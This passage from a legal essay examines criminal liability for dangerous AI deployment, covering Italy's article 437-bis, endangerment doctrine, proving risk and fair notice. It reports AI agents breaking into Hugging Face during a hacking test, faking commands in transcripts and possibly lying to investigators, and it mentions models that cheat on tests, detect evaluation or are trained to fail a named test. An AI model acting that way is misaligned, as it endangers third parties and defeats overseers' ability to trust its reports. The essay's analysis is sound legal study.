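The offence would almost certainly not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, which is not one of the listed uses, and prosecutors would struggle to show that the break-in endangered anyone's life.

### The postponed duties

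The offence took effect before the safety duties it seems to rely on. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Italy will therefore have a crime of omitting safety measures for at least 14 months before most of those measures become compulsory.

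A developer could argue that it cannot omit measures that no law has yet laid down. It might add that nothing counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. Prosecutors could answer that other laws, such as those on medical devices and workplace safety, already require some precautions. They could also point out that in the June draft the words "laid down" described only the technical measures, so a complete lack of human oversight might be criminal whether or not any rule required it. Neither answer would help much against a frontier developer whose product is not a medical device and whose model people can use for almost anything.

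### Criticism and the government's reasons

Meta objected to almost every part of the draft. Its main complaint was that developers could not know in advance which measures a judge would consider suitable, since the draft did not refer to technical standards. A company could meet all the AI Act's requirements, have its system certified and still face prosecution. This raises both the constitutional issue of fair notice and the question of who should decide whether a system is safe enough. If certification guaranteed immunity, managers who had passed every official test could ignore their engineers' warnings, as in case 2.

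Meta also argued that a developer cannot foresee every way a criminal might use a general-purpose system, and that the law should punish the criminal rather than the developer. This is a fair point about misuse, but it is weaker when a system fails by itself or when the developer's own tests have revealed the danger.

Meta's third argument was that the AI Act relies on administrative fines, and it warned that a developer safe from prosecution in the other 26 member states could go to prison in Italy. According to Meta, Denmark was the only other country that had introduced criminal provisions when applying the Act, and it had limited them to fines. Companies might respond by offering Italians less capable products. But Meta accepted in the same document that member states have some discretion over criminal law, so Italy's choice may be unusual but lawful.

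Meta has an obvious interest in the outcome, and its submission exaggerates the draft's severity. Meta says the penalty is three to ten years, but that range applied only to the most serious form of alteration. It also says companies would face every available ban, but the government had left out the ban on doing business.

Its complaint about alteration is stronger, because the draft did not define the word, which could cover software updates and safety testing as well as hacking. The government's report makes clear that the offence was aimed at outsiders, and its title refers to "unlawful tampering", in the translation by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. But the draft's operative text applied to "whoever" alters a system. An engineer whose update accidentally made a system dangerous would probably lack *dolo*, and the reduced penalty for gross negligence did not extend to alteration,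 so the risk to her seems small.

Meta proposed that an omission should be criminal only if it breached a duty that the AI Act imposed on that defendant. This would make article 437-bis a hybrid offence, requiring both a breach and a danger. Developers would know more clearly what they were legally required to do. But until the postponed duties apply, prosecutors would have hardly any breaches to charge.

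Rinaldini is more sympathetic to the offence. She approves of the requirement of concrete danger because it means that not every technical or organisational lapse becomes a crime. But she is concerned about gross negligence, because even careful developers find it hard to predict what a complex system will do, and judges who read the offence broadly could convict people simply because their systems turned out to be dangerous. That would be strict liability in practice, and she thinks it would conflict with the Italian constitution's principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

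The government had addressed some of these worries before the hearings, in the report published by the Senato della Repubblica. It required concrete danger because parliament had told it to. It chose gross negligence over ordinary negligence to avoid criminalising every departure from technical standards, which change quickly in this field, and cited a 2017 law on medical negligence as its model. However, the comparison also supports Meta's case, because the medical law protects doctors who follow suitable official guidelines and the draft gave AI developers no such protection. The new rule for professional users does not resolve this problem.

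### The four cases in Italy

If the developer in the four cases were Italian and released an ordinary general-purpose model, its managers would probably not be guilty under article 437-bis in any of them, even the one in which 200 people die. Prosecutors would have to charge the deaths as homicide. An American developer could also argue that it did nothing in Italy, but Italian courts can try a crime whose consequences occur there.

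The results change if the company sells the model as a high-risk system, for example to sort emergency patients, and the law already requires the relevant safeguards. In case 1, though, the managers are still innocent of this offence, because the model was safe and the skipped test endangered nobody.

The outcome in Case 2 is uncertain. Passing the official tests would not automatically protect the managers, an advantage of this offence over a simple ban on skipping tests. But prosecutors would have to identify a measure that the managers should have adopted, perhaps human monitoring of long runs, and show that its absence put lives or state security at risk. As with manslaughter, the engineers' memo may not be enough.

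The managers in case 3 fit the offence best, because they knowingly deployed the model without the safeguards it needed. They could face up to five years in prison, or eight if the danger extended to state security. Their lawyers would presumably argue, as they might against a manslaughter charge, that the model's ability to attack is not enough to convict them.

The deaths in case 4 would make the danger much easier to prove, but under the June draft the managers would face the same sentencing range for this offence as in case 3. Any sentence for homicide would be added to that.

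## Proving that a deployment was dangerous when nobody was hurt

Reckless endangerment, knowing endangerment and Italy's article 437-bis all require prosecutors to prove a danger. Suppose the managers in case 3 go on trial a year after the launch. Their model has answered millions of questions and has never attacked a hospital. The defence will argue from this record that the model was safe, and prosecutors will have to explain in what sense it was still dangerous.

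### The unloaded gun

American courts have faced the same problem with empty guns, and they disagree. In 1986 Clarence Meier fired two shots on a farm in North Dakota, then walked towards a sheriff and his deputy with his rifle levelled at them. After arresting him, they found that the rifle was empty. In *State v. Meier* (1988), the Supreme Court of North Dakota upheld his conviction for reckless endangerment. The state's statute covers a "potential for harm" even if nobody is actually in jeopardy, and the court thought a pointed gun always has that potential, because people often wrongly believe that a gun is empty. One judge dissented, saying it was essential to know whether the rifle was loaded.

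In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), by contrast, the Superior Court of Pennsylvania overturned the conviction of Mary Trowbridge, who had pointed her son's unloaded BB gun at two police officers. Pennsylvania's statute uses the Model Penal Code's words "places or may place", but the court still required actual danger. It noted that legislators had copied the Code's offence but left out its presumption about pointed guns. New York's highest court similarly held in *People v. Chrysler* that a man who pointed a gun at an occupied police car and pulled the trigger had created no grave risk of death, because a jammed cartridge had disabled the gun.

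Another reason an empty gun can be dangerous, even in Pennsylvania, is that someone might shoot in response. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1981) discussed earlier cases with this risk, including one where the defendant pointed an unloaded pistol at people in a crowded bar.

The managers' lawyers would compare the model to Trowbridge's BB gun. Prosecutors would compare it to a loaded gun that nobody happened to fire, since the tests showed that it could disable hospital computers. But a police officer can open a rifle to see whether it is loaded, while no inspection can yet establish with the same certainty whether a model would ever have attacked a hospital.

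### Whose information counts?

In a Pennsylvania murder case, the defendant, Malone, put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third pull. The state's Supreme Court put the probability of a bad outcome at 60% or more. But the law professor Eric Johnson (2011) points out in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that the bullet was in the third chamber all along. Someone who knew every fact would have put the risk at zero for the first two pulls and at 100% for the third. By the same reasoning, every harmless deployment was certain to be harmless, so a court must leave some facts out of its assessment to find that one was risky.

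Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two legal theorists, conclude that risk exists only relative to what someone believes. They see no principled way of choosing which facts a reasonable person would know, so they would judge each person by that person's own estimate of the risk. *Retributivism Refined* (Simons 2010), a review of their book, explains that they would reduce the whole criminal law to one rule against knowingly taking unjustifiable risks. Under that rule, a manager who sincerely put the risk at one in a million might be innocent, however foolish her estimate, while a colleague who put it at 10% could be guilty even if every expert thought he was wrong. Simons objects that the rule would also criminalise taking tiny risks for a bad reason, and that it demands too much awareness from the worst offenders.

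Duff takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a person who creates a significant risk endangers others even if she could not have realised she was creating it.

Johnson's solution lies between these views. The Model Penal Code tells jurors to assess the risk from "the circumstances known to" the defendant, a phrase its drafters took from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Johnson stresses that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and justified. Suppose the managers in case 3 knew the test results but wrongly believed that hospitals had fixed the flaw the model exploited. Jurors would disregard that false belief and assess the risk from what the managers knew, without being bound by the managers' own estimate.

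Judges already apply a similar test when they review police searches. They ask whether the facts known to the officer gave probable cause, so a search that finds nothing can still have been justified. But Johnson's test, like the manslaughter rule in *Rose*, favours managers who avoid learning the relevant facts.

*The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* proposes replacing probability with a counterfactual question, much like the one courts ask about attempts that could not have succeeded. Jurors might consider how easily things could have gone differently. If one ordinary user request would have set off an attack, the deployment was dangerous.

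| How the court judges danger | What prosecutors need in case 3 | The managers' best reply |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Proof that the model was bound to attack | It never did |
| The managers' beliefs | Their private estimates | We thought the risk was tiny |
| The facts they knew | The results and memos they had read | The results showed ability, not inclination |
| What could easily have happened | A realistic route to an attack | Nobody has shown one |

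### Choosing a comparison

Prosecutors could try to avoid this argument by measuring how often similar conduct causes harm. But that rate depends on which conduct counts as similar, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. In *Meier*, the judges had in mind everyone who points a gun. Meier testified that he knew his rifle held only two cartridges, and he had fired both. If the comparison is with people who have just fired their last cartridge, there is almost no danger.

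The managers could compare their model with every AI model ever released, hardly any of which has attacked a hospital. Prosecutors would prefer to compare it with models that can disable hospital systems and have no safeguards. That group may contain only this model, in which case the group has no track record.

### Is risk itself a harm?

Whether risk is itself a harm affects what prosecutors should have to prove. The philosopher Claire Finkelstein addresses this question in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), and an essay in Lex Loci (2013) describes her view that exposing someone to a risk harms them, just as injuring them does. If she is right, patients in every hospital the model could have attacked were victims in case 3, and the offence is easier to justify.

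Stephen Perry objects that, if causes fix every outcome, some of the people exposed were always going to be hurt and the rest never were. Finkelstein replies, according to the essay, that this matters only if injury is the only harm that counts. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, sides with the critics, arguing that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests and that people who own a product with a hidden defect should not be able to sue until it injures them. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, applies a similar objection to criminal law, arguing that if a crime must involve harm, imposing a risk in the statistical sense should not be a crime.

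Prosecutors may be better off if risk is not a harm, because the wrong would then lie in taking an unjustified chance with other people's lives, and they could concentrate on what the managers knew when they took it. If risk is a harm, prosecutors arguably have to prove that it existed as a fact about the world, which is where the difficulty about complete information is worst. Legislators do not need Finkelstein's theory that risk is a harm to criminalise unjustified risk-taking, since they already criminalise drunk driving on empty roads.

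### How little a safe outcome proves

Suppose that one expert tells the jury the launch carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, and another says 0.1%. The pessimist expected a safe outcome with 95% probability and the optimist with 99.9%, so neither is surprised that nothing happened. The outcome multiplies the odds that the pessimist is right, compared with the optimist, by:

0.95 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.95

A juror who thought beforehand that the pessimist was as likely to be right as wrong should now be about 49% confident that the pessimist is right. It would take 46 harmless launches of this kind to cut the odds in the pessimist's favor to a tenth of what they were. A single catastrophe would multiply those odds by 50.

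| Pessimist | Optimist | Odds multiplied by, if safe | Odds multiplied by, if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 500 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 10 |

The managers' lawyers might answer that a year of safe operation is more than one observation. If the experts disagree about the risk in each month, 12 safe months would multiply the odds by about 0.55. But this assumes that each month is an independent test. If the model would attack only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, 12 safe months may be little more evidence than one.

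The arithmetic weakens the claim that events have proved the model safe, but it does not prove the model was dangerous. If two credible experts' estimates differ by a factor of 50, a juror may well have a reasonable doubt about which is right.

Prosecutors could reply that even the optimist's figure was too high a risk to accept. Johnson quotes a Texas court's statement that extreme risk depends on both the probability and magnitude of an injury. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths. In case 3, where an attack might kill 200 people, the same probability gives only 0.2 expected deaths, so this reply works better for the largest catastrophes.

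They could also argue that the managers knew about the disagreement, so the jury would not have to decide which expert was right. A manager who had heard both experts before the launch, and had no reason to prefer either, should have put the risk at about 2.5%, the average of their estimates.

### Test results

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. Both experts might accept that the model succeeds in 80% of simulated hospital attacks. The pessimist thinks there is a 6.25% chance that it will ever attempt a real one, and the optimist 0.125%. Multiplying by 80% gives their estimates of 5% and 0.1%, so the test results would not resolve their disagreement.

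Test results can also overstate or understate the danger. Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may behave better then than after release. Models also sometimes cheat, so a high score may overstate their skill at the task itself. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). A faulty test can also understate a model's skill. The creators of ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended, according to Wijk and colleagues.

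Testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did with its filters against hacking. A defendant could therefore argue that a frightening result may be weak evidence of how dangerous the version customers use is. This defence fails in case 3 because there were no safeguards.

### The company's own documents

A risk estimate that managers wrote down before the launch is especially valuable because hindsight cannot have influenced it. It also shows what they believed, which matters under almost any fault requirement. But as with the engineers' memos, companies may stop writing these estimates down.

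A company's own danger threshold can serve as an admission that a certain ability needs safeguards. The managers might reply that they set the threshold cautiously, well below the level at which anyone would be at risk, or that their rivals did the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 civil case that weakens the second excuse. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was normal at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

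Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has long used them. A safety case helps prosecutors because it sets out the assumptions the company relied on. If the managers in case 3 had signed one stating that a person must approve every action the model takes on a network, while knowing that no such approval step existed, jurors could see without estimating any probability that its conclusion was unsupported.

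A safety case can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the Fukushima disaster, formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A jury might give too much weight to a long document full of favourable tests.

### Expert witnesses

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether jurors hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. Johnson quotes the Court's remark that knowledge means more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation".

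An expert who had repeated the company's hacking tests could probably meet this standard. An expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% based on personal judgement would find it much harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check such forecasts against. An optimist's estimate of 0.1% would have the same problem, but excluding both figures would hurt prosecutors more because they have to prove the danger. Prosecutors can also lose evidence for reasons unrelated to science, as in the Grace trial, where the judge excluded most of the disputed documents.

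### The cost of reconstructing events

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how much work it takes to gather this kind of evidence. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to study less than a week of activity. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would include how the behaviour arose in training, could take weeks or months.

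A defence lawyer could challenge the evidence on several grounds. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents had faked, although the examples investigators found were small and obvious tests. Most transcripts were missing some activity. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had enough access to alter it fairly easily, though the investigators thought it unlikely that they had done so.

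The analysis had problems too. One of the AI agents helping the investigators overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. The investigators could not run the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

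Prosecutors could use subpoenas to get more evidence than the invited investigators did. But they would also need to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the investigation's scope. A jury would have to decide a similar question in case 3. The break-in gave investigators a victim and a set of dates to examine, but after a deployment that harmed nobody, they might not know where to start.

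### Presumptions

Legislators could make the danger easier to prove by adding a presumption like the Model Penal Code's for pointing a gun at someone. According to the commentary quoted in *Meier*, prosecutors must still prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but the judge tells jurors that they may treat the pointing as sufficient evidence of danger and recklessness. An AI statute could similarly let jurors infer danger if a company deployed a model above a capability threshold without the required safeguards.

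The inference has to be sensible. American courts allow jurors to draw such inferences, but the Constitution does not let a judge order them to presume an element of the crime. Long experience supports the presumption about guns. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is reasonable for deciding whom to regulate, but exceeding it would be weak evidence that a particular model endangered anyone, because the amount of training does not show what safeguards the model had.

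### Reversing the burden of proof

A stronger measure would make the developer prove that its model was safe, usually on the balance of probabilities. If jurors cannot choose between the two experts, prosecutors lose under the normal rule and the developer loses under the reversed one. The tiny effect of a safe outcome could then decide the case, because it would raise an evenly split juror's confidence in the optimist to 51%, just enough for the developer to win if the optimist's figure counts as safe. Legislators could avoid this by telling courts to judge the risk only on information available at launch.

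In the United States, prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, but legislators can often turn an issue into a defence and make the defendant prove it. Slabe's proposal would make reasonable precautions a defence of this kind. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states put the burden of proof on the defendant within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and whether defendants can still defend themselves properly.

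In 2004 the House of Lords decided two appeals together about when the law can make a defendant prove part of his defence. The judges let it require a drunk motorist in charge of a parked car to prove that he was not likely to drive it, since he knew his own plans best. But they would not make a man accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation prove that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned, because that might have been almost impossible and he faced up to ten years in prison. He only had to produce some evidence that he had taken no part, and prosecutors then had to prove that he had.

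Like the motorist, a frontier developer knows more than anyone else about its own precautions. But it may be unable to prove that its model would never have attacked a hospital, for the same reasons that prosecutors cannot prove the opposite. A fair law might therefore require the company to prove what it did to check and contain the model, and leave prosecutors to prove the danger. The case for reversing the burden of proof is stronger for a company facing a fine than for a manager facing years in prison.

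### Certification

A regulator could instead decide before a model's release whether it is safe enough. Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers' risk management. Their paper is about civil liability and draws on the American nuclear industry, where the law caps what operators must pay after an accident. A criminal version would make it an offence to deploy a model without a certificate, or to obtain one by lying. Jurors would then only have to decide whether the company had a certificate and had told the truth.

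The regulator would face the same scientific uncertainty as a jury, but it could refuse a certificate because of a doubt that would require a jury to acquit. It could also ask for more tests while the model was still available to examine. According to Kierans and colleagues, developers in aviation must document how they built and checked their software so that officials can audit it.

If the law covered only public releases, certification would not help when a company used a dangerous model only on its own premises. It might also protect the managers in case 2, unless the law invalidated a certificate when the company had withheld evidence of danger, such as the engineers' memo.

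## Fair notice: can a crime of unacceptable AI risk be clear enough?

Suppose Congress made it a crime to deploy an AI model that poses an "unacceptable risk" to the public. Even if prosecutors proved exactly how dangerous the model in case 3 was, its managers could argue that nobody had told them how much risk was unacceptable. The US Constitution forbids the government to imprison people without due process of law, and a conviction under a hopelessly unclear statute violates that guarantee. Courts call such a statute void for vagueness.

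### Why courts reject vague crimes

California police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times between March 1975 and January 1977. One officer stopped him for walking on an empty street late at night near a high-crime area. State law required people who loitered or wandered to give "credible and reliable" identification when an officer with grounds for suspicion asked for it. Lawson challenged the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983).

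The Court said that a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits and must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. It called the second requirement the more important one. California's law in effect let each officer decide what the crime was. The state's lawyers had said that, depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might only need to give his name and address or might have to answer questions about his route.

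The Court tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, but less when the penalties are criminal. Both considerations would apply to an AI offence. Frontier developers can pay lawyers to study a statute, so fair notice may be the smaller problem for them. Arbitrary enforcement could be worse, because a government that disliked one developer could prosecute it for "unacceptable" risk and ignore a rival that took the same risk. This is plausible, since Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes Anthropic as already targeted by "a capricious executive branch".

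### The risk of an imaginary crime

The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known decision on vague standards of risk is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but the law set a minimum of 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included any felony that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors said this covered Johnson's earlier crime of possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

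Under the Court's own precedents, judges could not ask what Johnson had done with the shotgun. They had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous that was. The Court found two problems with this:

1. Nobody knew how to identify the ordinary case. In an ordinary attempted burglary, the homeowner might chase the burglar and start a fight, or might shout from a window while the burglar ran away.
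2. Nobody knew how much risk was enough. The statute offered burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as comparisons, but these vary widely in how dangerous they are.

The two problems together made the clause void, though either alone might have been tolerable. The Court cited its own four earlier attempts to interpret the clause as evidence that nobody could apply it consistently.

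The government warned that dozens of other laws used phrases such as "substantial risk". The Court replied that it did not generally doubt the validity of those laws, because they apply the phrase to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion. Quoting a 1913 judgment, it noted that there are many cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Johnson* to a law the government was using to deport a man with two California burglary convictions. The law covered any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of force. It had no confusing list of comparisons, but judges still had to imagine an ordinary burglary to apply it, so the Court held that it was also too vague.

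A year later, *United States v. Davis* concerned two men who had robbed a series of shops in Texas. Prosecutors wanted longer sentences under a gun law with almost the same wording, and argued that the law would not be vague if jurors considered the actual robberies. The Court agreed, but decided by five votes to four that the wording did not allow this. The phrase "by its nature" referred to the type of crime, and judges could not rewrite the statute.

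Legislators drafting an AI offence can avoid this mistake by making liability depend on whether the particular deployment created a substantial risk of death, rather than on whether releasing a frontier model is dangerous "by its nature". They should also specify which risks count. In *Johnson*, the Court did not know whether to consider only the risk of the shotgun going off by accident or also the risk of its owner using it in a later crime. Similarly, a developer would want to know whether it must answer for crimes its users might commit.

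Even with careful drafting, the managers in case 3 could argue that the first problem in *Johnson* remains. Jurors know roughly what happens when someone fires a gun in a crowded street, but to judge an AI release that caused no harm, they would have to imagine how the model might have behaved. This is a serious complaint about fairness, but it would probably fail as a constitutional argument, because the managers made a real decision about a real model and courts have accepted open-ended terms elsewhere, including "imminent danger" in the *Protex* drum-cleaning case.

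"Unacceptable risk" is more vulnerable because it does not even identify the harm. It resembles the law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries that the Court struck down in 1921. In *Johnson*, the Court noted that charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously have broken that law, but the law was still invalid. Similarly, prosecutors could not defend an unclear AI offence just by describing a release that everyone would consider reckless.

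### How a fault requirement can help

A jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, of a conspiracy that included depriving shareholders of his "honest services", a phrase that federal fraud law barely explained. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the statute, mainly by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. Prosecutors had not accused Skilling of taking either, so his conduct fell outside it. The Court added that the fault requirement further reduced any problem of notice. If a person is guilty only when he intends to defraud people, he is unlikely to commit the crime by misreading the law.

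An AI offence that required recklessness would offer some of the same protection. The managers in case 3 at least knew about the danger, whereas a strict liability offence could surprise a developer that did not know its model was dangerous. However, a manager who knows that the risk is 1% may still not know whether 1% is legally substantial. Fault requirements work best when they concern a fact. "Knowing that the model can disable hospital computers without human help" is much clearer than "knowing that the model poses an unacceptable risk".

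### The European version

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from punishing people for conduct that was not a crime at the time. The European Court of Human Rights also reads it as requiring criminal law to be clear enough that people can foresee, with legal advice if necessary, that what they are doing is criminal.

The court applied this test in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. He complained that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The court accepted that the definition had grey areas but found no violation. It said that professionals should take special care over the legal risks of their work, and that a lawyer could have told him from earlier French cases that he might face prosecution.

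English law allows even more open wording. In 2004 two doctors appealed against their convictions for gross negligence manslaughter, arguing that the offence was circular because it required jurors to convict if the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal ruled that the offence was clear enough to satisfy Article 7.

These decisions would make it difficult for Meta to defeat Italy's new AI offence by arguing that developers cannot tell which safety measures a judge will expect, because Meta has plenty of lawyers to advise it. But the supermarket manager's lawyer would have had earlier cases to consult, and there are none yet on article 437-bis.

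### California's definition and Anthropic's draft bill

California's SB 53 sets clear thresholds for how much harm makes a risk catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage), but it sets no minimum probability, so readers have to infer one from the requirement that the risk be "material". The harm must also come from a single incident, and it is unclear whether a model that attacks ten hospitals over a weekend, killing ten people at each, has caused one incident or ten.

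This uncertainty is tolerable in SB 53 because the law uses the definition mainly to determine what large developers must plan for, report and publish, and its penalties are civil. A California State Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". A manager facing prison under the same definition could reasonably demand more precision.

Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use, but it would not create a crime. The government could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the threshold, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

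The table applies both tests to models that might kill people through a cyberattack without human oversight, assuming no other injuries or damage.

| Risk | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Could the government block the model under Anthropic's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of killing 40 people this week | No | No |
| 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 people this week | Only if 0.1% is "material" | Only if so small a chance can be "imminent" |
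| 90% chance of killing 5,000 people in three years' time | Yes | Probably not yet |

The first risk amounts to 36 expected deaths and the second to five, but only the second could meet either test. Other legislators have chosen different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI-backed Illinois bill, which would shield developers from some liability for disasters, sets its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Any figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it can still give clear notice, as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour does.

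Vague wording matters less in a power to block a model than in a crime, because nobody goes to prison for misjudging the threshold. Hashim explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the department itself suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive.

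Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but said that the threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue later, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. That is a good reason for a fast blocking power with a loose standard, but it doesn't justify an equally loose criminal offence, because years in prison cannot be given back, while a court can lift a mistaken block within days.

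### Defining superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill is much harder to apply. It covers systems that exhibit, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It does not specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field, or how many domains make a broad range. A model might outperform most lawyers and mathematicians and still fail at tasks an office assistant finds easy. "Easily" is also relative, since a change that takes one laboratory a weekend might take another a year.

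The summary also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Overthrowing" is fairly clear, but "undermining" might include flooding an election with false stories, and the ability to do that would not ordinarily be called superintelligence.

The bill itself is a little more precise, since it refers to exceeding human performance in "most" domains. But a court would still need a list of domains to decide what counts as "most". If the statute does not supply one, each prosecutor can choose a list that suits the case, which is the problem the Court saw in *Kolender*.

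### Compute and capability thresholds

The clearest AI rules set a threshold for computing operations. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests regulating companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A company can count its operations before it finishes training, so it has excellent notice of whether it will cross that threshold. But a small company with little revenue could build a dangerous model and remain outside the rules.

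Such a threshold also goes out of date. Anthropic accepts that the computing needed to train dangerous models may fall. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. A company could then train an equally dangerous model without crossing the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies would also cross it with models that experts no longer consider dangerous.

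Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. A statute could, for example, ban deploying a model without safeguards if it completes 75% of the tasks in a named hacking test. This would measure the danger more directly, but tests also become outdated. If the test had as many impossible tasks as ExploitGym, no model could reach 75% without cheating. Developers might also train a model to fail the named test while remaining good at hacking.

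### Lists and agency standards

Legislators could instead list forbidden acts, such as disabling the monitoring of a model that has escaped from a test environment. Managers would know what to avoid, but the list would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of.

Drug law has faced the problem of fair notice for decades. Chemists kept making small changes to banned drugs, so Congress also banned substances "substantially similar" to those on its list. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man who sold stimulants as bath salts argued that this ban was too vague. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because prosecutors had to prove he knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it illegal. An AI statute could combine a list with a similar catch-all, but chemists can compare two molecules more easily than engineers can compare two ways of losing control of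 a model.

An agency can update rules faster than Congress can. American drug law lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent hazard, and the Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this power in 1991. An AI regulator might similarly ban a newly discovered kind of deployment for a year while legislators considered a permanent rule. But unelected officials would then be defining crimes, perhaps under pressure from the companies they regulate. Anthropic's draft avoids this by giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Hashim calls the bill "remarkably rigid" because only Congress could strengthen the rules.

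### Asking first, or waiting for a warning

A company that fears breaking the federal law against bribing foreign officials can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which normally has 30 days to give an opinion. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal, which prosecutors can rebut. An AI regulator could offer the same service. To get an opinion, the managers in case 3 would have had to submit their test results and admit that the safeguards did not exist, and they would presumably have received a clear no. In case 2, an opinion should protect the managers only if they had disclosed the engineers' memo.

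Advance rulings require a regulator with enough experts to answer quickly. A thirty-day wait is long for a developer whose competitor is about to launch. Officials who are unsure may refuse to answer or approve too much. A company must also trust the regulator with its secrets.

A legislature could also allow prosecution only after a warning. Chicago tried this against street gangs, making it a crime to disobey a police order to stop loitering, which meant staying in one place "with no apparent purpose". The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) because it gave police too little guidance. Three justices also rejected the city's argument that the order gave fair notice, because the order came only after the person had already done what the ordinance prohibited. An AI regulator would therefore need clear criteria for issuing warnings. A court order to shut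 down a named model by a stated time would be much safer from a vagueness challenge, because the developer would know exactly what it had to do.

Requiring a warning means the first reckless deployment goes unpunished. In case 3, nobody outside the company knew about the danger, so nobody could have warned the managers. If a model's files are already public, an order to stop might achieve nothing.

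But the managers did have one precise warning if the danger threshold was in their company's own safety policy. California imposes civil penalties on companies that don't follow their published frameworks. A criminal version would give managers very clear notice, because their own company wrote the rule. It would also encourage companies to write vaguer policies or set higher thresholds, unless a regulator set minimum requirements for every policy.

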